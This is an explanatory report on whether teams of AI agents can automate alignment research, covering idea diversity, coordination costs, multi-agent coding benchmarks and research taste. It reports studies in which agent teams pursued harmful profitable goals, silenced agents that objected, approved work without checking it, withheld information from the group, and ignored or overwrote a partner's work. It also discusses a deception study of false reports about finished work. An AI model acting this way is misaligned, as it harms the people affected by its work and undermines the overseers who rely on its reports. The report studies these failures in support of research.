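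Another way to create variety is to give agents different roles. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents discussed and wrote. Groups playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, equivalent to 4.65 distinct ideas on the researchers' measure, although judges rated these proposals highest for quality. Groups playing junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08. The researchers attribute the lack of variety more to how the agents interacted than to the underlying model. Assigning roles is therefore a less reliable way to vary agents' ideas than giving them different things to work on, particularly if they then have to agree on a proposal.

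Developers can also combine different models, which helps somewhat. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five models and five ways of organising the agents. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models closed less than half of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. Ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were the closest together, averaging 0.518 apart. The other four models were much smaller open models.

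The comparison with people is not quite even. Each AI idea started from five related papers, which may have pulled it towards the middle of its area, while the human papers came from people with many different starting points. Models also tend to write in a uniform style, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. A 7.5% difference in average distance is hard to translate into missed discoveries. But the result does show that asking for originality is not enough, because the models were told to produce new ideas in every setup.

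### When scientists use AI

The same concern arises when people choose the research and use AI as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

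Hao and colleagues measured this by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely samples of papers that used AI and samples of papers that didn't were spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. Later papers that built on the same AI work also engaged with each other 22% less.

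An earlier version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), suggests that AI draws scientists towards subjects with a lot of data. Science could then get stuck at a local maximum, an explanation that is better than all similar ones but worse than some very different one. But the data can't show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists in data-rich areas may have more use for AI. Most of the papers also predate language models and used older techniques, such as image-recognition networks, so they are weak evidence about agents that choose their own approach.

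AI can also broaden research by supplying missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, did this for proteins whose structures nobody had determined. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development.

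### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each AI idea's research question and methods, separately, with those of the five starting papers. It found new methods in 90.4% of the ideas but a new question in only 10.5%. In computer science and the other technical fields, the agents almost always kept the existing question. Human papers often apply a new method to an old question too, and Tang and Yang give no matching figure for them, so it is unclear how unusual 10.5% is.

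Human teams show a similar split. *Embedding or bridging?* (Fu and Ding, 2026) followed up on Hao and colleagues' work by analyzing 489,409 papers that applied AI to other sciences. Teams that spanned departments or laboratories drew on a wider range of knowledge than teams within one unit, but the problems they studied were hardly more novel. Bringing in different expertise may therefore change how researchers approach a problem more than which problem they choose.

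The directions that Wen and colleagues assigned to agents in April were also different methods for tackling the same problem, which people had chosen. Still, they took agents beyond what the researchers would have tried, since several directions that the researchers had expected to fail worked. This is an advantage when agents are cheap enough to run on unpromising directions.

A developer could assign different questions just as easily. In the deception project, one agent might study false reports about finished work, another deception in medical advice, and a third whether the model believes its own reports. The April agents could all compare their progress on one scale, but agents working on different questions would have no common score, so someone would have to judge which questions deserved more time.

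## What does it cost to coordinate many researchers, human or AI?

Studies of people and of AI agents both suggest that the effort of coordinating depends less on the number of workers than on how closely their pieces have to fit together. Agents working on separate questions can ignore each other until someone has to combine their results, but if they share one experiment, a change by one can spoil the work of the rest from the start.

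### Pairs, modules and managers

A group of *n* workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine workers form 36 pairs. Roughly 3,000 scientists sign a paper from a large particle physics experiment, and they form about 4.5 million pairs. If every pair had to stay in touch, the members of a large group would have little time for research.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, someone has to divide the tasks again, and more pairs of people need to talk. Brooks admitted that this rule, now known as Brooks's law, was a gross simplification. It fits best when a project is already under way and its parts depend heavily on each other.

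Programmers get around Brooks's law mainly by dividing a program into modules with hidden inner workings. The rest of the program uses a module only through its interface, which specifies what goes in and what comes out. Someone who writes a sorting module can change the method at any time, as long as other modules still get back a sorted list. David Parnas proposed this in 1972. Brooks at first thought every programmer should see all the code, but twenty years after his book came out he conceded that Parnas had been right.

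Hierarchy also cuts the number of contacts. Suppose 3,000 people work in groups of ten, the 300 group leaders meet in groups of ten, and so on until three people remain at the top. The groups then contain about 15,000 pairs in total, compared with 4.5 million if everyone were in contact with everyone else. But a message between two people in distant branches may pass through six others, any of whom can drop or garble it.

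Modules also have a drawback, because someone has to choose the interfaces before the work starts. Choosing them well requires knowing how the parts will affect each other, which is often what researchers are trying to find out.

### Projects spread over several universities

*Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2005) studied 62 projects funded by one programme of the US National Science Foundation. Projects spread over several universities were less well coordinated than projects at a single university and reported fewer results, such as new knowledge, tools and trained students. Combining several disciplines did no comparable harm. Meeting in person partly made up for the distance, but email, websites and conference calls showed no clear benefit.

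Their follow-up, *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations* (2007), covered 491 projects. Researchers reported fewer results when more universities took part. They also did less to coordinate their work, although they presumably needed to do more, and the weaker coordination statistically explained much of the shortfall in results. However, the researchers were reporting on their own projects, and universities may join forces because a problem is hard, which could also explain some of the shortfall.

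Training may not fix this. The National Academies describe a workshop for academics funded to develop interdisciplinary ideas. Afterwards, participants felt more ready to collaborate and trusted each other more, but were no clearer about roles, goals or processes. In another study, early-career researchers who attended an "innovation lab" became more eager to submit grant proposals, but their productivity hardly differed from that of a comparison group. Written agreements about who does what look more promising, though the evidence comes mostly from small training programmes.

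### How ATLAS divides its work

The 3,000 physicists in the opening example could be those of ATLAS, one of the experiments at the European laboratory CERN that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. They belong to about 180 institutions around the world. ATLAS has managers, but they can't run it like a company, because universities and national laboratories employ the physicists and pay for the equipment. *Collisions and Collaboration* (2011), edited by Max Boisot and colleagues, describes how the institutions instead sign memoranda of understanding on what each will contribute. These memoranda are more like promises than enforceable contracts.

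The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing physicists at CERN, describes in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) how they keep their collaborations together. Their papers list all the authors alphabetically, so no one can easily claim a result as their own. Constant meetings and status reports let people follow work they aren't doing themselves. She contrasts this with molecular biology, where a researcher usually has their own project and expects personal credit for it.

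The work of ATLAS can be divided among many groups partly because they share one instrument, a detector 46 metres long, built in layers that each measure something different about the particles passing through. A group building one layer knows how much space it has, where the cables run and what signals the layer must deliver. If two parts don't fit together, the groups building them both find out. Once the detector is running, hundreds of people can analyse the same data for different purposes.

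The other feature is an agreed goal. The physicists knew from theory what traces a Higgs boson would leave, and they had settled in advance how strong the evidence had to be, so they could argue about methods without arguing about what counted as a discovery. Even so, coordination on this scale was slow, and the discovery came 20 years after ATLAS was founded.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

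Alignment researchers share some instruments, such as public benchmarks, open models and auditing tools like Petri, but sharing them doesn't ensure that results are compatible. Two teams can define deception differently and publish incompatible findings without ever noticing the conflict. Unlike ATLAS, the field also lacks an agreed goal, because researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment.

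Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". He means that quadrupling the size of a skilled team does not cut the time it needs to about a quarter. In his experience, each new researcher with enough vision to lead sets off in a new direction. For example, he sees no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed, but Soares has tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

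He attributes this to the size of the problem. There are so many possible approaches that researchers need an intuition to guide them, and the few people who have one each have a different one. In his deliberately crude model, every leader's approach succeeds after 30 years of work, so adding leaders saves no time.

One reply is that a field with more approaches is more likely to have a short one among them. Suppose an approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. On average, a single approach would take 30 years, and the shortest of four would take 18. Soares accepts that extra people save some time this way but doubts that they save much.

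Soares's evidence is also limited to a few people in a young field. A reader who agreed with him pointed out that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature enough for many people to work on them together. If so, the failure to stack may be temporary in alignment research. It may also apply mainly to leaders, since Soares sets aside incremental work, which is closer to what Anthropic's agents did.

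AI would change one part of the argument, because even if good intuitions are rare, a developer with one agent that has a good intuition could run a thousand copies of it, all willing to pursue the same approach. They would finish sooner than one agent only if the work can be split among them.

### Two agents, one program

Most of the direct evidence on coordination between AI agents comes from programming, where tests can show whether the pieces work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Programmers had checked beforehand that the features were compatible. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and tested both features. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the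 tasks, about half as often as a single agent adding both features.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on communication, which reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on which lines each would change without discussing what the code on those lines should do. Some ignored each other. In an exchange quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that an addition would cause a conflict, and its partner said it would make the addition anyway.

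Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not follow it. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. Pairs had conflicts 29.4% of the time when an agent described its plan in the first message, compared with 51.5% when neither did.

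In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some drop is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, and the actual results were clearly worse.

The researchers contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members. But they did not test human pairs, and the programmers Brooks described had similar trouble.

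Agents have since become much better at programming, but they still struggle to work in parallel. In November, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two kinds of task. In one, two requests called for incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. In the other, two pieces of code had to share an interface.

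| How the agents worked | Success on clashing requests | Success on shared interfaces | Cost on clashing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent did both jobs | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

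The costs are expressed as multiples of what one agent used for both jobs. For the clashing requests, Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks in which simply combining two separate correct solutions would fail, so those figures measure how agents cope with clashes, not how often clashes happen. Six combinations of open models and agent software gave similar results.

Checking each part separately did not solve the problem. Two agents that could each run the tests for their own request satisfied both requests only 38% of the time, while a single agent with both sets of tests did so 98% of the time. In most of the cases where two agents failed on clashing requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining their code worked.

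Taking turns recovered most of the loss, because the second agent could see the finished code and build on it. But this gives up the time that working in parallel was supposed to save, and with a hundred agents, each would have to wait for all those before it. Showing the second agent a history of its partner's edits made things worse. The second agent then overwrote its partner's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%, apparently because it mistook unfamiliar changes for failed attempts at its own task. A full research log may therefore mislead an agent unless it also states the purpose of each change.

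### When a team is worth the cost

CooperBench and its successor gave two agents tasks designed to cause conflict. Other studies have used a wider range of tasks, and in some of them teams do much better than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better simply by doing more work.

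On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for single agents. One member could study company filings while others looked at regulation or operations, and the lead then combined the findings. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item, while a team might assign separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although both steps were trivial. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

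Teams also needed between 58% and 515% more reasoning steps than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task. This pattern presumably explains the title of their 2026 article, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks.

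A team's speed also depends on how its tasks are assigned. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networked computers, which also work at the same time with only partial knowledge of each other. Teams of up to five agents completed sets of 20 programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose tasks among themselves, the median run was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

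The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the other teams. Their agents edited the same file at once, rewrote each other's files and started on tasks before the work they depended on was finished. The teams also spent more rounds talking without getting anything done. But they lost less time waiting for slow members, because a free agent could pick up any unfinished task.

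Assigning work in advance could not make dependent steps run in parallel. On the tasks with the most dependencies, teams with preassigned work were on average only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for.

Newer models can make better use of a team when they have a larger budget. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026), Samway, D'souza and colleagues had agents rebuild programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. Teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. This fits with Kim and colleagues' results, because Samway and colleagues let teams spend more. Single agents didn't get the same larger budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from teamwork.

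Sharing out the exploration before any code existed was most useful. Helpers tried the program in different ways and reported what it did. The lead then wrote everything itself. This worked as well as sharing out every stage, at half the cost. A strong lead with 16 cheap helpers exploring came within 1.4 points of a team with only strong members and cost 70% less. The benefit of adding helpers to write or test code levelled off after four. Additional writers split the program into more files, which the lead had to fit together.

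On a second benchmark, which supplied the program's file layout in advance, writing code became the most useful stage to share. That benchmark had only 16 tasks, but Parnas would have expected this result, because many workers can divide up the coding once someone has defined the modules and their interfaces.

Letting the agents on a team message each other did not improve the results. Most messages went to the lead, who received the senders' reports anyway.

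Developers already run larger teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can split a task among up to 300 agents. *Avalon-M1* also describes a project by Nicholas Carlini in which 16 agents coordinated through a shared task list. Having more agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large bug, which they could not divide among themselves.

### Goals and warnings that get lost

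Dividing a task can also change what a team is trying to do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents 12 business tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful. In one, the agents built a news recommender, and false stories attracted more views. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more of the business goal than single agents but followed the ethical principles Anthropic had trained into the model less closely. People who rated some of the business proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

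The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually did not. When some agents objected, others stopped emailing them and carried on. In the programming tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and a hospital task, but remained just as large in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent difference between teams and single agents. So dividing work among agents doesn't always make a model behave less ethically, but good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team.

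This risk also exists in research. In the deception project, a lead agent might ask one helper to make the test tasks harder and another to speed up the scoring, without telling either that the model under study must not detect that it is being tested. Either helper could then do its task well but reveal the test to the model, which would ruin the experiment.

Agents may also keep useful information to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, models had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, whereas the British laser builders had rivals. Small rewards for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and clear rules for communication helped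 those that were willing to cooperate but did it poorly. Both OpenAI models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Shared notes and fixed workflows

Anthropic's April experiment is more directly about alignment research. The nine agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code for others to use. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues compared several ways of sharing the findings. Searching a central database by keyword worked less well than giving every agent its own copy of all the findings. A more advanced search tool did not help much, because the agents' queries were still essentially keywords. With a local copy, they could browse and find things they wouldn't have known to look for.

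The researchers also tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained the model in full, analysed the results and started again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none, because it made them go on to a full training run even when an idea rested on an assumption they could have tested first with little compute. Both findings come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

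This need not conflict with the advantage of assigning tasks in advance, because the two kinds of structure differ. Mieczkowski and colleagues told agents which tasks were theirs and let them work out how to do them, whereas Anthropic's workflow prescribed how to do the research. The April agents also did better with assigned directions, as long as the directions were vague. For now, it seems sensible to decide who is responsible for what and let each agent choose the order of its steps.

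Anthropic's agents also had an unusually easy coordination problem. Each agent developed its own complete method, which a server scored. The agents could borrow ideas from each other, but their code didn't have to work together. The server and its score were something like ATLAS's shared instrument and agreed goal. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence of how well nine agents would build a single experiment together.

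### Which costs would AI agents avoid?

AI agents at one company avoid some of the work of coordinating a human team, since they don't need to travel, negotiate between universities or agree on the order of authors. Training newcomers, one of the main causes of Brooks's law, also takes much less work, because a new copy of an agent already has the old one's skills and only needs to read the project's notes. But an agent can take in only so much at once, so although nine agents can each browse everything the others have written, thousands could not.

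Other costs come from the task itself, so replacing people with agents doesn't remove them. If one step needs the result of another, someone has to wait. If two parts have to fit together, someone has to choose the interface and check that both sides follow it. Researchers who disagree about what they are trying to measure won't resolve that by exchanging messages faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents gained almost nothing from teamwork on tasks made up of dependent steps, even though they had no careers or time zones to work around.

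Agents also create problems of their own when they ignore a partner's plan, overwrite its work or forget the project's purpose. Better training may reduce these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 in two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, which is encouraging, but the results for Opus 4.8 on shared code show that a model that programs well can still work poorly with a partner.

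In the meantime, developers can often avoid splitting closely connected work. Human teams have to divide a large experiment because one person may not be able to write the tests, build the scoring and run the analysis in a reasonable time, but a fast agent may be able to do all three. In the deception project, one agent could define what counts as a lie and keep the test situations, scoring and analysis consistent with that definition. Other agents could search the literature beforehand, run the finished test on many models and try to reproduce the result independently, all without editing the same experiment.

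## Can AI agents judge which research is worth doing?

Before anyone can divide a project among agents, someone has to decide that it is worth doing. Research taste is the ability to judge this well without having seen the results. On the main test of taste in AI safety research, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those researchers initially agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so their judgments are an unreliable standard for measuring taste.

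### How often human reviewers agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

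The committees were even less consistent about the best work. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the other split decisions, 48% of the answers described a paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or similar earlier work that the other had missed.

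Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found a similar pattern in grant reviews. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81% to 82% of the weaker applications deserved funding, but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

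Grant reviewers have a harder job than conference reviewers because they judge research that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) put agreement among individual reviewers at 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

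Discussion made reviewers agree with others on their panel, but not with other panels. Agreement reached 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them. Pier et al. (2017) attribute much of this to conversations about what the scores should mean, which each panel settled differently. There is also no obvious type of reviewer to recruit instead. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small effects.

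### A test with 92 pairs of proposals

In August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, many based on projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

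Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (as good as one from a full-time alignment researcher). For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This avoids the problem with the NIH panels, whose members converged only with people they had talked to.

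| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all preferences before discussion and the second covers only the confident ones afterwards. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Discussion may mainly have taught the researchers when they had good reason to be confident. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so it could easily be several points off.

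In recordings of the discussions, about a third of the researchers' disagreements came from problems that a conversation can fix, such as a misread proposal, confusing text or earlier work that one person didn't know about. Another 44% were differences of judgment, where the researchers had different expectations of a technique or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project.

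For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The labels also come from only six of the ten researchers, one of whom supplied 38 of the 92.

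None of the 19 models came close to 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, scored 56%, more than Opus 5.

Even Fable 5's lead over guessing could be luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Two results hint at real ability, though. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, and its score was 62% after Baig and colleagues removed the four proposals that appeared most often.

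Some of the models' errors also have a cause that developers may be able to fix. Researchers and models had the same instructions, which were to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, but the models still favoured the proposal that answered the question better. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible and 47% without it. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible.

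### Why agreeing with experts is not the same as being right

TASTE can't show whether the researchers preferred the better proposals, because Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the problem with two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would agree perfectly but choose badly. Alignment researchers read much of the same work and may favor the same fashionable methods, which would raise their agreement without improving their choices.

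If a model were scored on how often it agreed with researchers, it would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong. A model that copied them perfectly would get full marks and consistently repeat their mistakes when choosing projects. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some inconsistency among reviewers can be useful because it stops them from rejecting the same type of paper every time. A field would lose that protection if it let one model choose its projects.

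Low scores on TASTE still aren't evidence of superior taste. To trust the choices of a model that scores 48%, a developer would need some other evidence, such as how the chosen projects turned out.

### Predicting which idea will work

Predicting which of two methods will do better on a benchmark is a narrower kind of judgment, and it can be checked against outcomes. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked a language model which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was too new for the model to have read about it in training.

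Without special training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right 77% of the time. (The 77% in TASTE is a separate figure that measures agreement between people.) On 45 pairs from language processing, the trained system got 29 right, while panels of five experts voting on each pair got 22. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the experts' total to 27.

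The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would before committing to a project. The pairs also came from published papers, where the new method usually beats the older ones, so a system could do well by picking the newer method. But the researchers found that this system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won. They also tested it on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas that other researchers had each spent over 100 hours carrying out. It got 21 right, which is encouraging but could be chance.

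Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained similar results with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training, their eight-billion-parameter model reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Their main test did not exclude papers that GPT-5 could have read, so its score may partly reflect memory.

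These results suggest that developers can train a model in this part of taste when they have thousands of past outcomes. People learn it more slowly, largely from mentors. But both studies gave the model the benchmark along with the two ideas. In the deception project, a trained predictor might help choose between two methods for making the model more honest. It could not help decide whether false reports about finished work were a better subject than deception in medical advice, and there is no set of past outcomes to train it on for that decision.

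### Choosing the next step

Most decisions in research are smaller than choosing a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) tested models on 129 moments when one of the company's researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. A model saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, won 64%.

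Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% figure does not show that the model chooses better than researchers do. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' steps in only about 20% of those. At these rates, Mythos Preview would win most comparisons overall only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' choices were poor.

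The judge also knew the outcome of only the researcher's step. Nobody carried out the model's step, which might have run into problems of its own. Since the judge was also Claude, it may have preferred suggestions that resembled what it would have written. The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

### Africa's forecast

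The alignment researcher David Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, published in March, that carrying out experiments is no longer the main limit on alignment research. The limit, in his view, is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He expects a task to become automatable sooner if its results are cheap to check, its goal is clear, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data and it draws on few fields at once. He uses these properties to divide research into four categories:

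| Category | Example in alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| C. Making concerns precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from brainstorming with AI, with no big change within 18 months |
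| D. Choosing directions | Deciding what the field should focus on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks that in category C, an AI model can already propose 20 ways to define a concern, but a person still has to recognise which one captures what mattered about the concern. He reports that three of the five research programmes he considered still lacked the right precise questions.

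His evidence is weakest on categories C and D, where his claim is most important. He calls the quantitative evidence on category C "thin", and his case on category D rests mainly on nobody claiming to have automated it. TASTE has since reported some numbers for category D that fit his view. But his 18-month period runs until September 2027, and TASTE did not test whether models can make a vague concern precise.

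Africa also describes two things that would prove him wrong. One is new ways of checking claims about alignment, which would turn some of category C into ordinary technical work. The other is that taste turns out to be a product of general reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly. Anthropic raises a similar possibility, noting that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and became good at it. The results on predicting outcomes give some support to the idea of sudden improvement, since a few thousand examples took GPT-4.1 from guessing to 77%.

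### Can many cheap attempts replace taste?

In their account of the April experiment, Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste at all. They argue that if good taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, agents might do equally well by trying enough different ones. An elegant idea can perform worse than a simple one, and testing both may be the most efficient way to find out.

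Suppose 2% of ideas work. An agent that tries 100 ideas at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher whose taste raises the success rate to 10% needs only about 20 attempts for the same chance. The roughly 80 attempts saved would cost $4,000 at $50 each, which is hardly worth a senior researcher's time, but $80 million at $1 million each. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that everyone can recognise a success.

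The April experiment, with its short training runs and automatic scoring, came close to meeting those conditions. Even there, the agents relied on judgment as well as variety. Wen and colleagues contrast them with an evolutionary search, which keeps or drops ideas purely by score. If a promising method fails because of a bad setting, such a search may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. Judging a failed run is easier, though, than judging an untried idea.

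The argument weakens when attempts are expensive. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme takes two people four months and can use up to $120,000 of computing. A hundred such projects would take about 67 years of fellows' time and up to $12 million of computing. Agents could do much of the fellows' work, but they would still need the computing. Testing ideas on small models first costs less, but it can reject ideas that would work on larger ones. In April, methods that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) mostly failed on small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

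Human reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. When research is expensive and has a clear measure of success, a developer could therefore use people or trained predictors to reject the weakest ideas, then spread the budget over a varied set of the rest. This would avoid most of the wasted attempts without requiring anyone to predict which idea will work best.

Trying more ideas doesn't replace research taste when nobody can score the results. If a hundred agents each proposed a different account of how future models might come to deceive their developers, someone would still have to decide which account to believe.

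## Can AI agents design experiments and interpret them soundly?

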